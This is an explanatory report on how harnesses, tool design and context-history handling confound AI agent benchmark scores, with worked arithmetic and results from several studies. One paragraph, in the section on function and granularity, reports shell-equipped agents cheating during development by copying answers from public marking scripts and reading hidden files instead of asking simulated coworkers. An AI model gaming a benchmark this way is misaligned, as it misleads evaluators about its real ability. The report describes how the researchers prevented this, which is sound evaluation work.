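# Controlling for Tools, Context History and Other Confounds in AI Agent Evaluations

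## How an agent's score is produced

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands, changing files, querying a database or operating a web browser. It works through a task in many steps, whereas a chatbot would give a single answer. Developers and independent evaluators test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), give debugging software and finding security vulnerabilities as typical tasks. An agent's score is usually its success rate, the percentage of tasks it completed.

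Leaderboards tend to print that percentage next to the name of a model, but the model and its harness produced it together. The model is a trained neural network with fixed weights that takes in text and puts out text. The harness, which many sources call a "scaffold", is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls, manages its history and decides when to stop. In Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together. The guide also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate program that hands out the tasks and marks the results. In this report, "harness" on its own means the agent's harness.

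### One step of a run

Suppose the task is to fix a website whose login page lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. The agent starts with a copy of the site's code and a short description of the bug. The steps that follow are close to those that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The harness first assembles the model's input, starting with general instructions on how to work and what the agent may touch. It then adds the tool schemas, which are machine-readable descriptions of each tool's name, purpose and arguments. For example, the Codex schema for the shell tool, which runs commands on the computer, has a one-line description and lists a command (required), a working directory and a time limit. The bug description comes next. From the second step on, the input also includes the history, which is the record of earlier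 messages, reasoning, tool calls and results.

The model replies with either a closing message or a request to use a tool. Here the first reply might be a request to run a shell command that searches the code for the word "password". This request is only text, and nothing has run yet. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, stress this difference between a proposed call and an executed action. To execute the call, the harness parses the reply (picks out the tool's name and arguments), checks the call, runs the command and captures its output. It then appends both the call and the output to the history and queries the model again with the longer input.

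In the next steps, the model might open the login file, edit it and run the site's tests. One test fails, the harness adds the output to the history, and the model requests another edit. Eventually the model replies with a message and no tool call, and the harness ends the run. A run can include hundreds of tool calls, but every model has a context window, a limit on the text it can take in at one step. In a long run, the harness must therefore shorten the history.

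An agent is scored after it finishes, and its final message normally doesn't count, because an agent may report that it has fixed a login page when it has not. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, a repair succeeds only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the other tests still pass.

A different harness could have changed the course of the run at almost every point in this sequence. If a tool call has a small formatting error, one harness may repair it and run the command, while another returns an error message and lets the model try again. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, point out that the same attempted action can therefore succeed under one configuration and fail under another. Stopping rules also affect the result. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing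 LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, allowed 50 steps per task in an experiment, and under such a limit a model that would have found the faulty line at step 60 fails. Codex comes with instruction files written for particular models, so an evaluator who swaps the model may also unintentionally change part of the input.

### The agent as a pair

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, turn this description into a definition. A harness, for them, is three procedures:

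- one that builds the context, the text shown to the model at the current step, from the state of the run;
- one that carries out the model's action, collects the result and updates the state;
- one that decides whether the run is over.

The harness repeatedly builds a context, gets a reply from the model, executes it and updates the state until the stopping procedure ends the run. The state includes the history, the files, any plan, the condition of the agent's environment and the remaining budget.

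The model appears only once in this definition, where it receives the context, which may contain much less than the state. If the harness has left the output of the failed login test out of the context, the model cannot use it, although the output may still be in a log file on the same machine. More generally, Zhang and colleagues write that the model has no memory between steps except what the harness feeds back to it. The model assigns a probability to each possible reply to a given context, and the harness receives one reply drawn from those probabilities. The same agent can therefore pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, which is why careful evaluators run each task several times and average the results.

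An agent is a pair (M, H), where M is the model and H is the harness it runs in. Zhang and colleagues write its benchmark score as B(M, H). When each task is either passed or failed, B(M, H) is the success rate averaged over tasks and repeated runs. This notation assumes that the tasks, the test machine and the marking rule are fixed. Changing any of them would also change the score.

A published score of 60% is thus the value of B(M, H) for one model and one harness. The score alone doesn't show how much each contributed. The harness's contribution is often too large to ignore. The same model's score can differ by tens of points between harnesses, and *Harness-Bench* (2026) measured a gap of 39.2 points for one Qwen model.

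### What a confound is

A confound is a factor that differs between two compared agents and affects the score, so that a reader mistakes its effect for a difference in ability. An invented case shows how this happens. Model A scores 60% in a harness with good tools. Model B scores 55% in a harness with poor ones. A reader who sees only the two scores concludes that A is the better model by 5 percentage points. Now suppose that the good tools are worth 10 points to whichever model has them. The full set of scores would be these:

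| | Poor tools | Good tools |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% |
| Model B | 55% | 65% |

When both models have the same tools, B leads by 5 points, whether the tools are good or poor. The published comparison used the top right and bottom left cells, which put the models in the wrong order.

The same arithmetic works for any two agents. Write M₁ and H₁ for the model and harness of one, M₂ and H₂ for those of the other. The gap between their scores splits into two parts:

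B(M₁, H₁) − B(M₂, H₂) = [B(M₁, H₁) − B(M₂, H₁)] + [B(M₂, H₁) − B(M₂, H₂)]

The first bracket compares the two models in the same harness, and the second gives the effect of changing the harness with the model held fixed. In the example, with A as M₁ and the good tools as H₁, the observed gap of 5 points is −5 from the models plus 10 from the tools. Both brackets contain B(M₂, H₁), the score of model B with the good tools. Nobody ran that test, and its result can't be calculated from the two published scores.

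Good tools may help one model more than the other, though the example assumed they help both equally. If they add 10 points to A's score but only 2 to B's, then A leads by 60 to 57 with good tools and B leads by 55 to 50 with poor ones. The part of a harness's effect that depends on the model inside it is called the interaction. When it is this large, which model is better depends on the harness. *When Agents Fail* (2026) ran several models in several harnesses and found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within one benchmark.

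Giving every model the same harness removes one source of error but may leave another, because a defect in the harness may affect some models more than others. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's account of an Anthropic engineer's advice, describes a newer model that seemed to have improved at a database query task. The model had started capping the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When the engineer fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

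### Three questions a score may answer

Whether a difference in tools is a confound depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Zhu and colleagues' rule is to declare in advance whether the test compares models alone or whole agents, and which outside conditions it will vary on purpose. Any other material difference is an uncontrolled confound. So the good tools confound a comparison of models A and B, but they belong in a comparison of two finished products because they are part of what the customer pays for.

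One use of a score is to compare models under equal conditions. The evaluator picks one harness H and compares B(M₁, H) with B(M₂, H). The result holds for that harness. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a wind tunnel, where engineers test two wing shapes in the same airflow and learn how they perform in that flow, but not necessarily in other conditions.

Someone about to use an agent needs to know instead how well that agent works as a whole. The right figure is B(M, H) for the model and harness as they will actually run, and removing the special tools or the instructions tuned to the model would be a mistake. In Zhu and colleagues' motor-racing analogy, this score is the lap time, which depends on the car, driver, tyres and strategy together, while an engine test bench measures only the engine.

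The two questions need different runs, so *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested each of its five models in two harnesses. One was the harness associated with the model's own family, such as Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code for Claude Opus 5. The other was a plain loop of reasoning and action shared by all five models. Each model's sampling settings, which control the randomness of its replies, were the same in both harnesses so that they could not become a confound.

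Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model to show its best performance. In the notation, the target is the largest value of B(M, H) over all the harnesses one might build. Nobody can try them all, so evaluators report the best result they found, and a better harness may still exist. Giving every model the same harness can be the wrong policy here, because a harness that suits one model may hold another back. Similarly, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, says that a prompt that works badly on a given model reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one. On this view, how strictly to standardise depends on the goal of the evaluation. The guidance leaves agent tests formally out of scope but notes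 that many of its practices apply to them. It also warns evaluators to tune their setup on different test items from those used for the final score, because otherwise the setup that scores best may only be the one that happens to fit those items.

In the invented figures, model B's 55% is the right number for some of these questions but not for others. A company choosing between the two agents as sold can rely on it, since A's agent does complete more tasks, 60% against 55%. It would mislead a laboratory that wants a model for its own harness, because B beats A when both have the same tools, whether good or poor. It would also lead a safety evaluator to underestimate B's capability by at least 10 points. Testing under equal conditions can mislead too. If a tester put both models in the harness with poor tools, B would win by 55% to 50%. That is a fair comparison of the models under those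 conditions, but it would mislead the company, which can choose A with its good tools.

### Decisions that rest on scores

Scores inform purchases of AI systems. NIST, the US standards institute, expects sound evaluation practice to inform AI procurement, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft US guidance on testing. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* reports that CAISI, which is part of NIST, has since agreed to support the evaluation needs of a platform through which federal agencies obtain AI systems.

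Research claims also rest on these scores, often on small differences between them. Zhang and colleagues observe that papers report shifts of 2 to 4 percentage points as meaningful advances in models, although changing the harness can easily produce a larger shift. They worry that crediting models for gains that came from elsewhere steers funding and research effort towards models. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, describe the same difficulty among developers working on a harness, who see a benchmark score move by a few points and don't know why.

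In safety testing, a score that is too low is usually more dangerous than one that is too high. If a model fails a test of dangerous skills because its tools were poor, the developer may release it because of that result, and a malicious user with better tools may then get better performance from it than the test measured. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses this risk. Its Appendix 3.2, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to the capabilities of potential misusers and to the model's expected use. Its examples of what to adapt include tools and scaffolding.

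## How tool design changes success rates

Adapting the tools in a harness can mean changing different parts of a tool. A tool's function is what it can do, such as change a file or look up a customer. Its granularity is how much one call covers. For example, one tool may both edit a file and run the tests, or each action may have its own tool. A tool also has a name, a description and a schema, which are all the model sees of it before a call, and it returns an output or an error message.

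### SWE-agent and the first measurements

Early coding agents typically used existing software, such as the Linux shell. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that a language model is a new kind of user with its own weaknesses, and they built an interface to suit it. Its search commands list at most 50 matches and prompt the model for a narrower query if there are more. Its file viewer shows 100 lines at a time. Its edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result, and a syntax checker rejects edits that would break the code.

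With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent repaired 18.0% of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the SWE-bench tasks, and the same model with a plain shell repaired 11.0%. Both agents had seen a worked demonstration. The SWE-agent paper's headline gain is larger, at 10.7 points, because it compares SWE-agent with a shell agent that had not seen a demonstration and repaired only 7.3%. The gap is 7 points when both agents see a demonstration and 9 when neither does, so the headline figure is slightly confounded by the demonstration.

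Yang and colleagues then changed one component at a time and left the rest of the interface alone, a procedure known as ablation.

| Part changed | Version tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full interface | 18.0% |
| Editing | Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| Editing | No edit command, only shell utilities | 10.3% |
| Search | Matches shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Search | No search commands | 15.7% |
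| File viewer | 30 lines at a time | 14.3% |
| File viewer | Whole file at once | 12.7% |

Removing the edit command lowered the success rate the most. Without it, the model had to rewrite whole files or use a shell utility that handles multi-line changes badly, and neither method displays the result. More surprisingly, in the search rows, one search tool did worse than none. It showed matches one by one, as a text editor does for a person, and the model tended to step through every match, long after a person would have stopped, until it had used up its budget or its context window.

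A difference of three percentage points on this benchmark is nine tasks, so chance may explain part of the smaller differences. Chance is less likely to explain the 7.7-point drop when the edit command is removed.

The interface also suited one model more than another. Yang and colleagues developed it around GPT-4 Turbo, then tried Claude 3 Opus in it. On the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% and Claude 3 Opus solved 10.5%. In a much simpler set-up, where a search program picks out files and the model writes a repair in one go, Claude 3 Opus solved 3.8% and GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3%. The two set-ups differ in far more than their tools, but the choice between them changed which model scored higher.

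### Function and granularity

The 2024 result favoured special tools over the shell. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, found the reverse on office work. They compared bash, the most common Linux shell, with catalogues of typed tools, each with its own schema and a single job, such as reading the messages in a chat channel. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, keeping the base prompt and stopping rule the same throughout. The two benchmarks were TheAgentCompany, which has 174 tasks in a simulated software firm with chat, file storage and project tracking, and APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law. The scores below give credit for partly finished tasks.

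| Tools offered | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Typed tools, called from a program | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Bash and typed tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |
| Bash | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |

Averaged over the two models, agents scored 24.6 points higher with bash than with typed tools on TheAgentCompany (95% confidence interval 20.6 to 29.0) and 6.2 points higher on APEX-Agents (3.6 to 8.7). Opus 4.8 fully completed 24.1% of TheAgentCompany tasks with typed tools and 50.6% with bash. Adding typed tools to bash made no detectable difference on either benchmark.

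The comparison between the shell and typed tools changed what the tools could do as well as how narrow they were, so it does not establish that one broad tool beats many narrow ones. TheAgentCompany came without typed tools. Mak and colleagues wrote 60 of their own, which do not reach every part of the services that the shell can reach. Agents with only typed tools mostly failed because they left work unfinished or ran into access problems, which is consistent with this difference in reach.

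The second row of the table helps separate the two. There the model had the same typed functions but could write a short program that chained them, looped over them and returned only the final result. It scored 3.5 points higher than with ordinary typed calls on TheAgentCompany (0.8 to 6.2) and 1.5 points lower on APEX-Agents, though chance could explain that drop. Combining calls therefore seems to account for little of bash's lead. Missing functions may account for much of the rest, as may developers' heavy training of current models on bash. On TheAgentCompany, only 65% of the program calls succeeded, against 92% of the bash calls. The study's results don't show how much each factor contributed.

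A broad tool also gives agents more ways to cheat. During development, agents with a shell copied answers from the benchmark's public marking scripts, or read the files behind the simulated coworkers when they were supposed to ask the coworkers. Mak and colleagues blocked access to the scripts and encrypted the files before the reported runs. Without these precautions, some of bash's advantage would have come from cheating.

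*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner test of granularity. In this Apple benchmark, agents act on photographs and screenshots in simulated phone apps. Its 511 tools are also combined into smaller sets of 276, 165 and 30. For instance, a combined calendar tool might take "create" or "delete" as an argument, where the full set has a separate tool for each. All four sets call the same underlying code and can make the same changes, so they differ only in how they divide the functions among tools. Success rates varied little between sets and followed no clear pattern.

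The number of steps did change, but the direction depended on the model. Qwen 3.5 averaged 45.5 steps with 165 tools and 61.4 with 30, while GPT-5.4 dropped from 27.8 steps with the full set to 23.3 with the smallest. The benchmark allows 100 steps, so a model can work slowly and still finish. Under a limit of 50, Qwen would probably have failed some tasks with 30 tools that it could finish with 165, and the difference in efficiency would have become a difference in success rate.

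The size of a toolset may matter more when every schema is in the model's context. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, the model searches for tools as it needs them and keeps only a small set in context. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard and can also call 158 tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software. The harness normally shows the model only the tools relevant to the application in use. When it put all 158 in Gemini 2.5 Pro's context, the success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. Most of the loss came from tasks where tools would have helped, and the model completed fewer of those tasks by using a tool.

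### Names, descriptions and schemas

A model that cannot see a tool's code has to infer what the tool does from the accompanying text, which is often poor. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 servers that offer tools through the MCP standard. About 73% of the servers had repeated tool names, and in 3,449 cases a description gave the wrong meaning for a parameter.

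To find out whether such defects matter, they wrote good and poor versions of tool descriptions while leaving the code unchanged. They replaced the tool names with random identifiers so that an informative name could not make up for a bad description. GPT-4o mini then chose among the tools for 1,000 requests, 100 for each of ten servers. The model selected a tool 17.8% of the time when the description made its purpose clear and 6.2% of the time when it did not. Correct information about behaviour and parameters raised the selection rate from 7.1% to 15.9%. Completeness raised it by 5.9 percentage points and brevity by only 1.5. A clear statement of purpose mattered most for vague requests such as "Read file", which give the model little other information.

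In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues took ten groups of five real servers that do the same job and rewrote the description of one server in each group. The model chose the server with the rewritten description 72% of the time, compared with 20% if it had chosen evenly among the five.

These results measure tool selection, and the agents in the study did not have to complete any tasks. In the second experiment, better selection could hardly have improved completion, because any of the five servers could do the job. Even when only one tool is right, the model must still supply the right arguments, understand the output and carry out the rest of the task. Suppose a model picks the right tool 80% of the time, always fails after a wrong pick, and completes 30% of tasks after a right one. Its success rate is 0.80 × 0.30 = 24%. Raising selection accuracy by 10 points, to 90%, raises the success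 rate by only 3 points, to 27%.

Ma and colleagues observed something similar between two real models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus found and called the expected tools almost equally often, yet Opus succeeded on 48.8% of the tasks and Sonnet on 33.7%. In over half of its failures, Opus followed the right procedure but misread an image, an error that better tool descriptions could not have fixed.

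A schema adds rules that a program can check, such as which arguments a tool requires and which values it accepts. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) tested whether this format helps when the information stays the same. They generated both a prose description and a formal schema for each tool from one master specification. A very small model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, worked on eight software diagnosis tasks with limits of 3 to 12 steps.

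The model made an average of 5.39 invalid calls per run with prose and 3.72 with schemas, but its success rate was zero in both cases. The drop in invalid calls did not help because calls that were valid but did nothing useful for the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03 per run. Including calls that were well formed but failed when run, the model made 6.86 bad calls per run with prose and 6.75 with schemas. With schemas, it formatted more calls correctly but still did not choose the ones the task needed. A stronger model might have completed tasks with the valid calls, and because every score was zero, the experiment could not have detected a smaller benefit. It does show that a fall in format errors is weak evidence of a better agent.

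Even the order of the tool descriptions may matter. Jia and colleagues normally list tools alphabetically. When they shuffled the list, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 20.5% to 22.7%. The whole increase came from tasks where the tools offered no gain in efficiency, and they could only guess at the cause. The increase may be partly noise, but an evaluator who compares two harnesses should still keep the order the same, since this takes no extra work.

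### Outputs and error messages

Once a tool has run, its output may be the model's only evidence of what happened. The file viewer in SWE-agent showed that both too little and too much output can hurt performance. The content of the output also matters, as a case from *AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) shows. AT-AT is a Netflix system in which a coding agent reads the logs of earlier runs and then edits the tools. It can change their descriptions and code, but not the agent that uses them. The paper tested it on a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with GPT-4.1 as the service agent.

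In one airline task, a customer says he made a booking 10 hours ago and demands a full refund, which the rules allow within 24 hours. The booking is actually about 13 days old. The original lookup tool returned the booking date, and the agent's instructions contained the current time, so the agent could have caught the false claim. Instead, it accepted the claim and paid the refund. When an edited version of the tool also returned the hours since booking (320.95) and a field stating that the booking was outside the 24-hour period, the agent refused the refund.

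Error messages appear when a call fails, and early failures tend to lead to more. In 51.7% of SWE-agent's runs on the full benchmark, at least one edit failed. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after a single failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%. The syntax checker interrupts this sequence by discarding a faulty edit, showing the model the error and the surrounding code, and asking it to try again. The checker was worth 3 points in the ablation, but that figure combines the effect of keeping broken code out of the file with the effect of explaining what was wrong.

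Sigdel and Baral tested the explanation by itself in a third version of their tools. The schemas stayed the same, but a failed call returned a structured message naming the faulty field and the expected value. Invalid calls stayed at 3.72 per run and useless valid calls at 3.03, the same as with ordinary errors. A model that small may be unable to use such advice, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones. These experiments largely do not measure the benefit of better wording separately from the benefit of blocking a bad action.

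### When a tool does part of the task

A success rate can also stay the same while the work the agent does changes. In one telephone task from Ravichandran and colleagues, a customer abroad has no mobile data. Airplane mode and a data-saving mode are on, and roaming is disabled on the account. To enable roaming, the agent must know which of the account's three lines belongs to the customer's phone number.

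AT-AT added a new tool that takes a phone number and returns the line. The agent called it, learned that the line was L1002 and that roaming was off, and immediately enabled roaming. In the comparison run, AT-AT could edit only descriptions, so the agent still had the old customer lookup, which returns three line numbers with nothing to tell them apart. The agent asked the customer to identify the line, looked up L1001 and then L1002, and enabled roaming on the second. The agent completed the task in both runs, but the new tool eliminated a question to the customer and two lookups.

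The same search went wrong in a similar task, where the agent without the new tool looked up L1001, missed that its number was not the caller's, diagnosed the wrong line and transferred the customer to a human. It stopped at the wrong line in 7 of 30 runs. The agent with the new tool worked on the right line in all five of its runs. Because the extra lookups cause failures in only some runs, an average over many runs will show a gain that a single pair of successful runs does not.

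Whether the new tool removed an obstacle or did part of the agent's job depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If the aim is to measure how well a model diagnoses faults on a phone, finding the customer's line is a clerical step, and an awkward lookup tool makes that diagnostic skill harder to measure. If the aim is to measure care with customer records, matching the number to the line is the skill being tested, and the new tool does it for the agent.

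The refund case is harder to defend as the removal of an obstacle, because the edited tool compared the customer's claim with the date on record, and that comparison is central to deciding on a refund. This is useful in a finished product because it makes wrong refunds less likely. But when models are being compared, even if they all get the same tool, the benchmark can no longer distinguish a model that would have checked the date from one that would have believed the customer, since both can now pass.

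Tools built from a benchmark's own tasks need particular care. Jia and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write code for every task in their benchmark, then turned the code that worked into 72 tools. They added 192 tools from existing servers. At least two reviewers checked each tool, and duplicates and tools that fitted only a single task were removed, leaving 158. This screening reduces the risk that a tool is simply a stored answer. The remaining tools can still suit the tasks unusually well, so gains from them may be larger than a user would see with tools made for other purposes.

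With a limit of 15 steps, the tools raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 7.4% to 20.5% and o3's from 8.3% to 20.4%, but Qwen2.5-VL's only from 11.4% to 15.8%. Qwen therefore went from the highest score of the three with only a mouse and keyboard to the lowest with tools. o3 wrote some of the tools, but this does not seem to have given it a special advantage, since Gemini gained slightly more. More likely, the two versions of the test measure different skills. One tool call can replace several clicks (installing an extension in a code editor takes at least four steps by mouse and one by tool), so a model that is poor at clicking but good at choosing tools has much more to gain.

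### Runs that used a tool and runs that ignored it

Agents can usually choose whether to use a tool, which can mislead evaluators when they read the logs. *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding* (Paipuru, 2026) tested CodeCompass, a tool that takes a file name and returns the other files connected to that file in the code. The agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to make 30 different changes to one web application. Its score was the share of the necessary files that it opened or edited, which shows whether it looked in the right places but not whether its changes worked.

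In the 88 runs that offered CodeCompass, the agent was told to call it before making any edit, but it did so in only 37. Those 37 runs averaged 99.5%, and the 51 in which the agent didn't use the tool averaged 80.2%. The tool may not have caused this 19-point difference, so getting the agent to call it in the other 51 runs might not raise their average to 99%.

However, the agent decided when to call the tool, and its choices differed greatly across three kinds of task. Ten tasks involved files that a keyword search can find. Ten involved files linked through chains of imports, the statements by which one file uses another. In the last ten, the necessary files shared no wording with the task description.

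| Kind of task | Score without the tool | Score with the tool on offer | Runs that called it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search is enough | 90.0% | 88.9% | 6 of 27 |
| Linked by imports | 79.7% | 76.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Hidden links | 76.2% | 99.4% | 31 of 31 |
| All tasks | 82.0% | 88.3% | 37 of 88 |

Nearly all the runs that used the tool were on tasks with hidden links, and none of the runs that didn't use it were. The 19-point difference therefore comes from comparing two different sets of tasks. The tool's effect on the import tasks is unknown because the agent never called it on them.

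Splitting the runs by kind of task doesn't remove the problem. On the keyword tasks, the 27 runs that had the tool scored 88.9%, while runs without it scored 90.0%. The published averages imply that, of those 27, the six that used the tool scored about 100% and the 21 that ignored it about 86%. That 14-point gap may exist because the six were on easier tasks or were going well for other reasons.

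The fair comparison is between runs where the tool was available and runs where it was not, whether or not the agent used it, because the experimenter, rather than the agent, chose which runs had it. Across all tasks, this comparison gives a gain of 6.3 points, a third of what the first reading suggested. On tasks with hidden links, the gain is 23.2 points, more than the first reading suggested. CodeCompass probably helps a great deal on tasks with hidden links, and it had no visible effect on the other two kinds of task.

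Even the 23.2-point gain includes the effect of a prompt checklist as well as that of the tool. In a first round on the hidden-link tasks, the agent called CodeCompass in 30 of 35 runs and scored 96.6%. Paipuru then moved a compulsory checklist to the end of the prompt. The agent called the tool in every run after that, and its score rose to 99.4%. The runs without the tool had no checklist. Judging by the first round, the checklist added about 3 points and the tool, with its original instructions, added about 20.

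### How to test a tool

An evaluator can measure the quality of a tool by running the same model in two harnesses that differ only in their version of the tool, then comparing the scores. The other tools, the prompt, the order of the schemas and the limit on steps all stay the same.

It is hard to change only one part at a time. Ravichandran and colleagues compared their full system with a version that could edit only tool descriptions. On the telephone tasks, the success rate was 29.5% with the original tools, 31.2% with edited descriptions, and 36.8% with edits to both descriptions and code. Only the last is a statistically significant improvement on the original. This suggests that what a tool does and returns matters more than how its description reads. But the full system also received extracts from earlier runs in its prompt, while the restricted version had to find them in the files,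 which may explain some of the gap. Descriptions can matter more elsewhere. The same paper cites a study by Hasan and colleagues of 856 MCP tools, in which fuller descriptions raised both the median success rate and the number of steps.

When a test compares two versions of a tool's description, granularity or error messages, both versions should call the same underlying code, as Ma and colleagues' four toolsets do. If the question is about the format of descriptions, both descriptions should also contain the same facts, and Sigdel and Baral's single master specification is a simple way to ensure this. If the new version can do something the old one could not, the evaluator should report it as a new function. The evaluator should also state whether the agent could have reached the same result with the old tools, and whether the new function performs a step that the benchmark was meant to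 test.

The evaluator, not the agent, should decide which version of the tools each run uses. The simplest design is to run every task several times with each version and compare the results task by task, so that hard tasks count equally for both. Ravichandran and colleagues ran each task 30 times per version and used only tasks that AT-AT had not seen when it edited the tools. They applied a paired permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the labels "old" and "new" at random within each pair and counts how often a gap as large as the real one appears by chance. By this test, the 7.3-point gain on the telephone tasks was significant (p = 0.003), but the 7.0-point gain on the airline tasks was not (p = 0.23).

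The effect of a tool can vary greatly between models, so testing on one model is seldom enough. When Ravichandran and colleagues repeated their procedure with five models together, the average on the telephone tasks went from 41.4% to 40.7%, so the gain found with GPT-4.1 did not carry over to the group. AT-AT produced new edits for that test, though, and these may just have been worse.

Finally, the harness should log whether the agent called the tool, whether the call was valid and how many steps the run took. Evaluators can use these records to help explain a result, but should not use them to choose which runs to compare. To measure what a tool does when an agent uses it, an evaluator can have the harness force a call at the start of every run in one group and withhold the tool from the other. Paipuru recommends forced calls for the same reason. If the call is optional and the agent makes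 it in only a few runs, an unchanged success rate may mean that the tool is useful but its description did not lead the agent to try it.

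## What the harness keeps from the history

When a run outgrows the context window, the harness has to choose which parts of the history to show the model at each step. It must also decide how to handle the model's private reasoning, the text that many models write before a reply or tool call and that users normally don't see.

A harness that retains reasoning supplies the model's earlier reasoning text again at later steps. A harness that discards it leaves the model with a record of its actions but not the reasons for them. Evaluators can discard reasoning accidentally, because providers often hide the text and pass it from step to step only through a feature of their API, the interface other programs use to query the model. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a harness that uses the company's Responses API can keep GPT-5.6's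 reasoning by sending the previous response's identifier with each new request. A harness written for an older interface may lose the reasoning after every call.

When the history grows too long, the simplest remedy is truncation, which drops the oldest messages. Truncation needs no extra model call, but it discards the model's earliest findings first. Compaction replaces the history with a summary, which loses detail but can keep a discovery from step 3 available at step 300. Compaction also frees most of the context, while truncation keeps it nearly full for the rest of the run. OpenAI says a nearly full context can slightly impair performance.

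A harness can instead keep every message and shorten only the old tool results, which tend to take up the most room. Or it can let the model write notes and carry those forward, so the model chooses what to keep. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report, mentions another design, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, in which the model uses code to search a complete record of what it saw and did.

### What the model sees at step 50

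The differences are easiest to see in a game. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), agents play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. They have to try actions to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. After each action, the agent receives at least one frame, which is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic moves, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught.

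A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, 50 frames take 204,800 characters. Suppose that at step 3 of a game the model clicked a grey square, saw a bar rotate, and concluded in its private reasoning that clicking grey squares rotates bars. It needs that rule at step 50, on a later level.

| Treatment of the history | What the model sees at step 50 |
|---|---|
| Everything kept, if the window is large enough | All frames, moves and reasoning, including the rule |
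| Reasoning discarded, nothing else removed | All frames and moves, including the click at step 3, but not the rule |
| Truncation at 175,000 characters | At most the latest 42 frames, without the click or the rule |
| Compaction | A summary of the early steps, then recent steps in full; the rule, if the summary includes it |
| Old tool results shortened | Every move in order, recent frames in full, and only the top and bottom of older frames; the rule, if the harness also retains reasoning |
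| Notes | The current frame and the model's notes; the rule, if the model wrote it down |

If the harness has discarded only the reasoning, the model can infer the rule again from the click and the frames before and after it, but it has to do so every time the rule matters. If the harness also truncates the history, that evidence is gone too, and the model must click grey squares again to find out what they do. The two policies together can therefore do more damage than either alone. However, keeping the reasoning lengthens the history, so the run reaches the limit sooner.

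### GPT-5.6 Sol with and without its reasoning

The original official harness for ARC-AGI-3 discarded the model's private reasoning after each game action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see the past moves that remained in the history, with brief notes on them.

ARC-AGI-3 scores compare the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number that people needed, so an agent that finishes a level after wandering scores lower than one that goes straight to the solution. Reasoning does not count as an action. The scores are given as percentages, but they are not success rates. OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set of games.

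In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on these games. In the official harness, Sol spent a long time on each action and made little progress. OpenAI then ran Sol in its own harness, which retained reasoning and used compaction. Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens (the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model writes). It also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

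OpenAI found that Sol thought less before each action when its earlier reasoning was available, because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch. The drop in output is consistent with this, since output would have risen if the new harness had helped by letting Sol think more. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so Sol may have learned to rely on that reasoning and put little into visible notes. If so, a model trained differently might lose less in the official harness.

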